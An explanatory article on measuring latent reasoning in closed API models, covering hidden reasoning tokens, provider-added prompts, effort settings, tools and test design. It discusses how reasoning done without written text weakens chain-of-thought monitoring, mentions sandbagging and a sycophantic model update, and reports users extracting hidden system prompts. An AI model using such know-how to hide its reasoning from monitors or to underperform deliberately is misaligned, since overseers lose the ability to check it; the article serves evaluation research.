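# Testing closed AI models for latent capabilities when inference compute and training history are unknown

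## What a test through an API can show about a model

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI does not publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, so outsiders use GPT-4o by sending requests to OpenAI's servers through an application programming interface (API). A model that outsiders can use only in this way is called a closed API model. Researchers often want to know how much such a model can work out without writing out its reasoning, so they usually ask it questions and require an immediate answer.

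Suppose a tester asks GPT-4o "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", tells it to answer directly with no other text, and receives the correct answer, "Yoko Ono". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses this as an example of a two-hop question. Answering it requires two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, and the question doesn't name Lennon, who connects them.

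Three processes could have produced that reply. The model may have identified Lennon and used that to reach Ono, all within its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This is latent reasoning, and it is usually what the tester hopes to measure. The model may instead have used hidden reasoning, writing "the performer is John Lennon" before the answer in text that the provider did not pass on. Or it may have skipped Lennon altogether. Much writing about "Imagine" mentions Yoko Ono, so a model that learned from it could recall the whole answer, or take a shortcut from the song's title to a name that often appears near it. Hidden reasoning and recall are confounds here, meaning factors other than latent reasoning that could have produced the same result.

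More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Balesni and colleagues point to work in which researchers traced the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both genuine two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits. A score of 60% on a thousand two-hop questions may therefore reflect a mixture of two-hop reasoning and shortcuts, and no one can tell from the replies alone how much each contributed.

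### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, often of more than 100,000 entries. For each token of a reply, the model runs one calculation, called a forward pass, which starts from all the tokens so far and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts another pass.

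Within a pass, the calculation goes through a stack of layers in a fixed order, so each layer can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones. GPT-4o and most of its competitors are transformers. Each layer of a transformer first moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, a step called attention, and then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

To answer the "Imagine" question, the model has to retrieve "John Lennon" in one layer and Lennon's spouse in a later one. Balesni and colleagues explain that if the fact about the song is stored in the 20th layer and the fact about the marriage in the 10th, the model retrieves Lennon's name too late in the pass to use it to look up Ono. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, with one copy of each, about half of all pairs would be in the wrong order.

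A model can avoid this problem by writing down the middle step. Once the tokens "John Lennon" are in the text, they enter the next pass at the first layer, and the model only has to look up his spouse. Intermediate steps that a model produces as tokens before its answer are called written reasoning, or chain of thought, whether or not the user sees them.

A model acquires its weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it gains most of its factual knowledge there. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by training it to follow instructions, decline some requests and, for reasoning models, write long chains of thought before answering. The model's training history consists of all the data and stages up to its latest update.

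Outsiders rarely know what a closed API model was trained on, so they cannot check for contamination, meaning training data that includes test questions, answers or close variants. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work in which memorised answers explained most, but not all, of models' scores on two-hop questions without written reasoning. They do not treat this finding as settled, because filtering documents at the scale of a pretraining corpus is notoriously hard.

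A request to an API specifies a model, one or more messages and a few options. A system message holds standing instructions and a user message holds the question. The provider's software joins these into a single text, with markers that show the role of each message. The options usually include temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and a cap on the number of tokens. The response contains the reply and some metadata, typically a token count, but not the activations or a full record of what the provider's servers did. The tester therefore does not know the inference-time compute, meaning all the computation spent on answering the request, including any hidden reasoning, repeated sampling, tools and helper models. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, the tester downloads the weights and runs every pass, and so knows how much compute was used.

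A carefully designed request can partly make up for limited access to a closed model. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) set the temperature to 0, capped replies at 10 tokens and had each model signal its answer through the language of its reply. A typical item told the model to respond to an unrelated task in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if the reverse is true. The model had to choose the language at the start of its reply, which left no room for visible working. GPT-4.5 scored highest of the 18 models, at about 75%. But this design controls only the returned text. Hagendorff and Fabi left out reasoning models, in some cases because their thinking steps were not transparent, and could not rule out that the models they did test relied on superficial cues in the prompt.

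### Two meanings of "latent capability"

Writers use the phrase "latent capability" in two ways, which call for different tests. It can mean latent reasoning, as above, in which the model works through intermediate steps without writing tokens for them. It can also mean something the model can do but does not show under the prompts or settings tested, which is more clearly called unelicited capability. Balesni and colleagues warn that "negative results may miss latent capabilities while positive results may overstate them". The warning applies to both meanings, though the causes of these errors differ.

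In a test of latent reasoning, hidden reasoning inflates the score because the tester attributes to the activations work that the model did in tokens. Recall and shortcuts also inflate it, since they let the model answer without reasoning. Missing knowledge deflates the score. A model that has never learned who performed a song will fail the two-hop question however well it combines facts. Researchers therefore also ask the two single-fact questions separately and measure the compositionality gap, a term Balesni and colleagues take from earlier work. The gap is the share of two-hop questions the model gets wrong among those where it knows both facts. An artificial set-up can also deflate the score. When Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts, performance without written reasoning ranged from chance to clearly above it, depending on how the models had encountered the facts.

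When testing for unelicited capability, the main worry is a score that is too low. A poor prompt, a tight token limit or a habit of refusing can hide an ability the model has. So can sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging in a study published in December 2025. Contamination raises the score, because a model does better on questions it has already seen than on new ones of the same difficulty. Undisclosed tools or helper models also inflate the score if the claim is about the model alone, but not if it is about the service customers use.

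A no-reasoning condition, which is meant to make the model answer at once without written reasoning, is right for measuring latent reasoning but can understate what the model can do at its best. If a model scored 20% on hard questions under this condition and 90% when allowed to write out its reasoning, the 20% would be a fair starting point for a claim about latent reasoning but a badly wrong estimate of the model's ability to answer such questions.

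### Why a few hidden tokens matter

A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a longer prompt adds computation but no serial steps, which are steps that each build on the one before. In a model with L layers, one forward pass gives about L serial steps.

If the model writes k hidden tokens before the answer, it needs k passes to write them and one more to produce the first token of the answer. Each pass can build on the tokens from earlier passes, so the total is about (k + 1)L. For a model with L = 100, the total is 100 if it answers at once and 51 × 100 = 5,100 if it first writes 50 hidden tokens, which is a sentence or two of English.

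The 5,100 steps are an upper limit on sequential work, and a model may use few of them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) stresses that in a transformer, results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the written tokens. The 5,100 steps are therefore 51 runs of 100, linked by single tokens that each carry at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. That is enough for the "Imagine" question, because the model can write "John Lennon" in two or three tokens and then has only a one-fact question left to answer. Hidden text too short to notice from outside can therefore invalidate a test of two-hop latent reasoning.

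"Layer" is also a loose unit, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, since it is unclear whether a normalisation operation, say, should count as one. They count elementary operations along the longest path through the computation instead, and arrive at an upper bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, at its maximum text length. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

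depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the width of the model (how many numbers it keeps for each token), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers and d and S both equal to 8,192, one pass has a depth of 100 × (52 + 13 + 17) = 8,200. Fifty hidden tokens still multiply the depth by about 51, to roughly 418,000, so the choice of unit does not affect the argument.

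Both papers restart the count whenever the model produces a readable token, because they assume an overseer who can read the reasoning. That suits a developer with access to the hidden text, but an outside tester sees only the answer and so cannot see any of the 418,000.

The estimate of L steps per pass assumes that each layer runs once and that only tokens pass from one forward pass to the next. This does not hold for looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers several times. Nor does it hold for designs that feed activations back into the model in place of tokens, which multiplies the depth by the number of rounds. Outsiders also do not know the depth of closed models. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth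 either, so L cannot be calculated from this statement.

Theorists have also proved limits on what transformers can compute without writing intermediate steps. Such transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose number of components grows only moderately, and whose components perform only simple operations such as taking a majority vote. Letting the model write intermediate tokens provably enlarges the range of problems it can solve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently cannot be solved by any low-depth circuit.

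These results concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, and Balesni and colleagues doubt how much they constrain frontier models with more than a hundred layers. They do not settle the "Imagine" case, because two lookups fit easily into a hundred layers. They are more useful for harder tasks. If a model immediately gives correct answers to new problems that seem to need thousands of dependent steps, and nobody knows a parallel method for solving them, hidden reasoning or an unusual architecture becomes a more likely explanation than a single ordinary pass.

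### Why it matters how much a model can do without writing

Testing for latent capabilities is of practical interest mainly for the oversight of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one model typically checks another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this kind of monitoring, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. The case for it is partly that if a model has to write out its reasoning to do any task hard enough to be dangerous, the dangerous part should leave a trace in the text. That argument becomes weaker the more the model can do in its activations alone.

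Recent measurements suggest that models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning than earlier models could. AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without written steps improves as pretrained models get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help. OpenAI's researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

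Whether reading a model's text is enough depends only partly on latent reasoning. Written reasoning does not always reflect the process that led to the answer, so a model may write at length and still omit what matters. A monitor that also examines actions can catch some misbehaviour that never appears in the reasoning. But how much a model can do without writing is one of the few parts of the problem that people outside the developer can try to measure. Anyone who repeated the mathematics test on a closed model through its API would face the same difficulty as with Yoko Ono. Before treating 40 minutes as a measure of latent reasoning, they would need reason to believe that the model produced no hidden text and had not been trained on the problems.

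## How computation can be added between the prompt and the answer

A request to a closed API model goes through several stages before the answer comes back, and the tester sees little of most of them. The provider's software may add its own text to the prompt. It then selects a model and a machine to run it on. The model may write hidden reasoning, use tools such as web search, or share the work among several copies of itself. In a longer conversation, the software also controls how much of its own earlier reasoning the model can still read.

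There are three grades of evidence for these changes. A change is documented if the provider describes it, measured if outsiders have observed it, and possible if nobody has shown that it happens but nothing rules it out.

| Stage | What may change | What the user sees | Likely effect on a score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | The date; rules on length and style | Usually nothing | Up or down | Measured for the date; unconfirmed reports of the wording |
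| Routing | A stronger or weaker model; a server with a lower token limit | Sometimes the name of the model or server | Up or down | Documented for ChatGPT and gateways; merely possible for direct API calls |
| Hidden reasoning | From no tokens to tens of thousands | A token count, sometimes a summary | Usually up | Documented and measured for reasoning models; merely possible for GPT-4o |
| Server-side tools | Web search; running code | Depends on the provider | Usually up | Documented, mostly as an option; merely possible if nobody asked for them |
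| Parallel work | Several attempts or agents behind one answer | A larger token bill | Usually up | Documented as an option; merely possible if nobody asked for it |
| Earlier reasoning | The software keeps or discards it | On newer OpenAI models, a field that shows which | Down if discarded during a long task | Documented and measured |

### Instructions and dates that the provider adds

OpenAI's software adds the current date to its models' prompts. In August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, the programmer Simon Willison sent the model the words "current date" through the API and got the right answer, as he reports in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025). A model has no clock, so the date must have come from text that OpenAI had added to the prompt. When Willison then supplied a system message telling GPT-5 to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his message had not replaced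 the added text.

The rest of that text is less certain. Another user got GPT-5 to output what appeared to be all of it, including a verbosity setting of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10 and an unexplained line, "Juice: 64". Models can make up such text, and Willison could not reproduce it. He thought it was probably accurate, because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before, and when he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity" it answered about 3 out of 10.

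A date that the provider adds to the prompt can spoil a test. In an OpenAI forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes testing an agent that reads old search results and works out the next suitable date for an event. The test works only if the model treats the day of the search as today. The developer told four models to act as if it were 6 February 2026, then asked them the date. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models answered 6 February. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, the date in OpenAI's added text, and wrote that it was following the system message over the developer's instruction. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions this way, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A scheduling test would therefore give GPT-5 mini a lower score for following OpenAI's added text, but would not penalise GPT-5.2.

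A second user in the same thread posted a longer text, apparently extracted from GPT-5.2, with instructions to be concise and "start directly with the answer". If the text is genuine, it matters more than the date for a question like the one about "Imagine". A model that would otherwise have begun with "The performer is John Lennon" might go straight to a name, and do worse on questions where writing out the steps would have helped. This would not affect hidden reasoning, because the verbosity setting applies only to the final answer.

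The API can also change the order of the text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that, from GPT-6.2 onwards, the API places a request's top-level instructions after the input. The same code can therefore produce prompts in a different order for different models.

### Which model and which machine answer

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT, the name covered several models. OpenAI describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and what the user says. Writing "think hard about this" could switch the model. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions. A score from questions typed into ChatGPT could therefore mix several models in unknown proportions. In the API, developers selected one of the reasoning models by name.

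Many testers reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards each request to a company that hosts the model. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Piyush Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam through the gateway OpenRouter, which by default spreads requests across several hosts. One host of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, limited each response to about 4,000 tokens, while another allowed about 16,000. R1's reasoning counts towards the limit, so the stricter host would have cut the model off on the hardest problems, where it reasons longest. Akimitsu excluded that host. Some hosts also run open-weight models at reduced numerical precision to save money, which changes the models' answers.

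A gateway can alter the request as well. OpenAI's API rejects the temperature setting for its reasoning models, but when Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 through OpenRouter, the model answered normally. The gateway had apparently dropped the setting without reporting it.

A direct API call to a named model avoids both the ChatGPT router and the gateway. A provider could still serve a different model under the same name, which requires separate checks.

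### Hidden reasoning and its default level

Reasoning models routinely produce hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's guide, its models produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. The API withholds the text but reports the number of tokens, and OpenAI bills the tokens as output.

Users can ask for a summary of the reasoning, but an empty summary doesn't mean that the model did no reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 assessed cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It used an average of 1,709 to 3,550 hidden tokens per case, depending on the prompt. With the plainest of the three prompts, the summary was empty half the time.

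The amount of reasoning depends on an effort setting, which for OpenAI's models can run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max". If the tester leaves the setting out, the provider chooses the level. The setting can greatly affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the organisation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at max with ARC Prize's standard test software.

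Knowing that a model can reason is therefore not enough to tell how much it reasoned on a given call. In a pilot for the economics exam, Akimitsu labelled some models as capable of reasoning and then called them without any reasoning setting. Several returned no hidden tokens, and a few returned many thousands. OpenRouter's information was no more useful than Akimitsu's own labels, because it records whether a model accepts a reasoning setting, and almost every current model does.

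In the main experiment, 17 models produced hidden reasoning by default and averaged 66.5% accuracy on the unaltered problems. Another 16 could produce hidden reasoning but did not when called this way, and they averaged 54.9%. The 5 models with no reasoning mode averaged 44.3%. The groups contain different models, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of reasoning. A tester who assumed that every model with a reasoning mode had used it would have been wrong about 16 of the 33.

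A model can write out reasoning in its visible answer even when its hidden token count is zero. Akimitsu notes that the Claude Opus models worked through the problems this way. GPT-5.5, when asked for an explanation, often used several hundred hidden tokens and returned only a single word or number. Across all the models, 58% of responses to prompts that did not ask for an explanation contained one.

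Default effort levels vary between models and can be hard to establish. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, in the documentation for its Inspect testing software, lists a default of high for Claude Opus 5, medium for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and none for Mistral's reasoning models. However, Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists "none" for GPT-5.1, and Akimitsu classed GPT-5.4 among the models that return no hidden tokens unless asked. For GPT-5.4 at least, the model's behaviour when called is better evidence than the Inspect table. If a published score names a model but not its effort level, readers have to guess which default applied when the test was run.

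### When "none" may not mean none

Many recent models do not let users turn off hidden reasoning by setting the effort to "none". OpenAI's API returns an error if a request to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or either GPT-6.2 model uses that value, and OpenAI advises developers to use "low" instead. An outsider repeating AISI's mathematics test on GPT-6 Astra therefore could not use this setting to turn the reasoning off.

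Some testing software accepts a reasoning effort of "none" but leaves reasoning on without raising an error. According to UK AISI, Inspect omits the setting for Claude Fable 5 and several other Anthropic models, which then reason at their default level. For Google's Gemini Pro models, it leaves reasoning on and logs a warning. Conversely, GPT-5.6 treats the effort level as a ceiling, so it may use no reasoning tokens on easy prompts even when the tester has asked for high effort.

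ARC Prize reports a score of 35.2% for GPT-6 Astra at reasoning effort "none", a setting that OpenAI's API rejects for this model. The score is twice the one at "low" and close to the 38.6% at "medium". The run also cost about $50,000, close to the $48,000 for the medium run. These results would make sense if the test software left out the setting and OpenAI's servers applied their default, which is medium. ARC Prize gives no explanation, so this is a guess, but the 35.2% should not be taken as performance without reasoning.

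In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, the user who posted the GPT-5.2 text makes the more serious claim that the model still reasons when the effort is "none", and that the API hides this by reporting reasoning tokens only once they exceed 128. If this were true, a model could write up to 128 hidden tokens, more than enough for "John Lennon", while the usage data showed zero.

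The claim is unverified. The user provides the extracted text, which includes the line "Juice: 25", but no measurements. OpenAI's current guide recommends "none" for tasks that do not benefit from any reasoning. It also says that the usage data shows the exact number of reasoning tokens, and it mentions no threshold. The guide does not discuss GPT-5.2 at this setting, but Microsoft says of GPT-5.1 that "none" "does not perform reasoning". When Akimitsu called GPT-5.5 at its default level, the usage data showed 29 reasoning tokens, which is some evidence against a general threshold. Someone would have to test GPT-5.2 directly to find out what it does at "none".

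The prompt may also affect how much a model reasons. In another forum post, *Need "reasoning: false" option for GPT-5*, a user asked GPT-5 for a translation at the default reasoning effort, adding "Juice: 0" and an instruction to disable its analysis channel. The API reported zero reasoning tokens. The user posted only one call and no comparison without the added lines, so the translation may simply have been easy enough to need no reasoning.

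### Whether GPT-4o reasons in hidden tokens

There is no known evidence that GPT-4o does any undisclosed reasoning, and OpenAI's documentation suggests that it does not. *Reasoning best practices* separates reasoning models such as o3 from "GPT models" such as GPT-4.1, a close relative of GPT-4o. The GPT-5 System Card names GPT-5's fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and its reasoning model as the successor to o3. The forum reports and outside measurements described above are all about later models.

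An outsider still cannot rule out hidden reasoning, because the documents describe how OpenAI classifies its models but not everything its servers do with a request. OpenAI would have to pay for reasoning it neither advertised nor billed, which is one reason to doubt that this happens, but the few hidden tokens that would invalidate a two-hop test cost very little.

There is better evidence that OpenAI has changed GPT-4o's instructions. In 2025, an update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed the system prompt of the version that remained in use. So "GPT-4o" has referred to different combinations of weights and instructions at different times.

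### Tools that run on the provider's servers

With web search, a model can answer the "Imagine" question without combining two facts or even knowing them. Code execution can have a similar effect on arithmetic and other tasks that a program handles well. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.6% on the BenchCAD benchmark without a Python tool and 83.4% with one.

Providers usually leave tools off in the API unless the developer asks for them, but testers should check, because xAI's documentation listed live search as on by default for its Grok models. Akimitsu had sent no search setting in the economics exam, so the Grok models might have been looking things up. To check, Akimitsu asked Grok 4.20 about a current topic three times through OpenRouter: with no search setting, with search off and with search on. Its instructions were to return a fixed phrase if it had no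 live data, and it returned that phrase all three times.

Even an explicit "on" had no effect, so OpenRouter was probably removing or overriding the setting. This suggests that search did not affect Akimitsu's exam, but direct calls to xAI might well have searched. It also shows that provider documentation can be wrong about what a particular user gets. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can search only when explicitly requested, also showed no sign of live data in a similar check.

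### Several attempts or agents behind one answer

A provider can also run a model several times and combine the results. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, and that the server makes five attempts and returns the majority answer. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the server can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program against a set of tests, it needs only one success. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A majority vote among five attempts can lower accuracy, for example from 40% to about 32% if the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails.

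In ChatGPT, OpenAI offered GPT-5 with a "pro" setting that used what it calls parallel test-time compute. The company did not rerun its safety evaluations with this setting, because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning model a strong proxy. The API now offers a pro mode for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. OpenAI says that this mode does more work per answer and that users pay for all of it, but does not say how the work is organised.

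GPT-5.6 also has an "ultra" setting in which, by default, four agents work in parallel. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes how it works: a primary agent hands out parts of the task to sub-agents, which work at the same time and return their results for it to combine. Developers can build the same arrangement in the API. OpenAI published these scores for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without ultra:

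| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with ultra | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating software flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

Gains of two or three points are large enough to change a ranking. On Terminal-Bench, ultra adds 3.1 points, while the gap between Sol and Terra, the next model down in the family, is 1.4 points. Readers can also easily miss that a score came from ultra. The main text of OpenAI's announcement attributes a score of 92.2% on BrowseComp to "GPT‑5.6 Sol", and only the results table shows that this was the ultra score.

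Ultra uses more tokens but often finishes sooner, so a quick answer can still have used a lot of computation. All of these arrangements are options the user selects. Nobody has shown that a provider runs an ordinary API request several times without saying so, though a user could not detect this from the returned text alone.

### What happens to earlier reasoning

In a conversation or a long task, a model's hidden reasoning from one step can be useful in the next. OpenAI's models released before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns by default, whereas the GPT-5.6 models keep it. A field in the response shows which policy applied. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the API removes reasoning if the developer edits an earlier part of the conversation, partly to make it harder for others to train models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI warns that removing the reasoning may make answers worse.

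How test software handles a model's earlier reasoning and messages can affect its score more than adding agents does. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3. It found that the official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move in a game and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the rules again each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old messages instead of deleting them, raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

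OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but ARC Prize later found an even larger difference with GPT-6 Astra. At max effort, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6% with software that kept its reasoning and summarised long conversations. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0% respectively. Because the second software made both changes, these comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

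Both scores are valid. ARC Prize's standard software tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions, while the other version shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers raises a "potential parity issue" but is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

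A single question, such as the one about "Imagine", doesn't depend on reasoning from earlier questions, but that reasoning can still affect the result. If a tester asks several related questions in one conversation, a model that keeps its hidden reasoning may already have written "John Lennon" while answering an earlier one. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this.

### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

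In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort. The company announced the change within the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

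On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and strange tool use. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

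On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The company later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

Anthropic says that none of this affected the API, so researchers who called the models directly should have seen no change. Outsiders cannot fully check that claim, and it does not cover results obtained through Claude Code in those weeks. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February and again in late March could have measured a decline even though the model's weights had not changed.

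Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the reported problems. The changes had reached different groups of users at different times, and many employees were using a different version of the program. Two unrelated internal changes also hid the reasoning bug during testing. An outside tester without access to the code, the server settings or the list of recent changes would have had the same difficulty.

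## Testing a model without written reasoning and checking that none took place

An outside tester cannot watch a provider's servers, but can design a test that blocks most hidden reasoning and may reveal the rest. The tester picks a model and a setting that allow no reasoning, asks for only the answer, caps the output length, sets aside replies that contain working, logs the token counts the provider reports, and measures how long the answer takes. Each step catches something the others miss, but all six together can still miss a few hidden tokens that the provider does not report.

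### Choosing the model and the setting

The simplest choice is a model whose provider says it has no reasoning mode, such as GPT-4o. A newer model has to accept a reasoning effort of "none", and the tester has to check that the setting reached the server. Either option excludes the reasoning that the provider offers as a feature, but not any reasoning that the provider does not document.

A model may still reason at its lowest reasoning setting. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested six closed models on the positions of objects in pictures, three with reasoning off and three at their lowest setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still did some reasoning before they answered. Gemini 4 Argon returned no reasoning counts, so nobody outside Google could tell whether it did too.

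Zhang gave each model its own correct description of a picture, then swapped the picture for one that contradicted the description. The three models with reasoning off answered from the description, while the other three answered from the new picture. In one of those latter cases, Claude Opus 5.5 used 196 hidden tokens. Hidden reasoning may account for the difference, but a reader who thought all six models had answered directly might conclude that some are simply better at looking again.

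### Asking for a bare answer

A typical prompt for mathematics problems appears in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. It tells the model to answer immediately in a fixed format and adds, "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." A few solved examples in the same format usually come first.

Models often disobey such instructions. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether the text around each answer contained an actual step of reasoning, as opposed to a stock phrase or a restatement of the question. Five people checked a sample of 600 replies and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 98.8% of them. The share of replies with visible reasoning was:

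| Type of question | Reasoning mode off or at its minimum | Also told to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended (mathematics) | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The three question types came from different benchmarks, so the content of the questions, rather than their format, might have caused the differences. To check, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, rewrote them in the other two formats, and tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on all three versions with its reasoning mode off. The format still made a clear difference. Visible reasoning appeared in 87% of replies to the original questions, 90% when the model had to produce the number itself, and 37% when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was right.

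A tester could therefore get more direct answers by asking yes-or-no questions, but a model that guesses will get half of them right, and checking a proposed answer is a different task from finding one. The question "Is the spouse of the performer of Imagine Yoko Ono?" gives the model both parts of the association that the tester was worried about.

Some APIs allow a stronger method called prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and the model must continue from there. Lei and colleagues began the replies of four models with "The answer is" and an opening bracket. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8%, which suggests that these models had relied heavily on written reasoning even with their reasoning mode off. Prefilling did not always prevent written reasoning. Some replies contained reasoning inside the bracket, and others gave an answer,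 reasoned about it and then changed it.

Lei and colleagues limit their claims to visible text. If a reply contains only the answer, the model did no working in the reply, but it may have done the same working in hidden tokens first.

### Capping the output

A cap on output tokens cuts off long explanations, but even ten tokens leave room for a reasoning step such as "John Lennon, so Yoko Ono". A one-token cap is stricter but only suits questions with very short answers. Hagendorff and Fabi's language-choice design avoids this problem because the model must indicate its answer by the language of its first word.

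Hagendorff and Fabi used GPT-4.5 to write their benchmark, with 250 items in each of eight categories, from arithmetic to moral and social reasoning. They presented each item with its two conditions in both orders, for 4,000 prompts in total. The correct reply was always in one of eight languages other than English. A system message gave an example and told the models to add no commentary. GPT-4.5 scored 75%, followed by Grok-2 at 67.2% and Llama 3.1 405B at 65.6%, while Llama 4 Scout scored 11.5%. GPT-4.5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the items.

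These scores are hard to interpret because English was never the correct choice. A model could score 100% by always switching language, or 0% by always replying in English, without solving any item. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore tested the models on a reversed set of 800 items in which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were not just switching language whenever the prompt mentioned one.

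A model that always replies in English would score 100% on the reversed set, so a high score there means little by itself. The average across the two sets is more useful, because a model that ignores the conditions and replies in English at any fixed rate will average 50%. If GPT-4.5 matched the 86.5% average on the reversed set, it would average about 81% across both, which is hard to explain without some reasoning. Llama 4 Scout would average only about 56% even with a perfect score on the reversed set.

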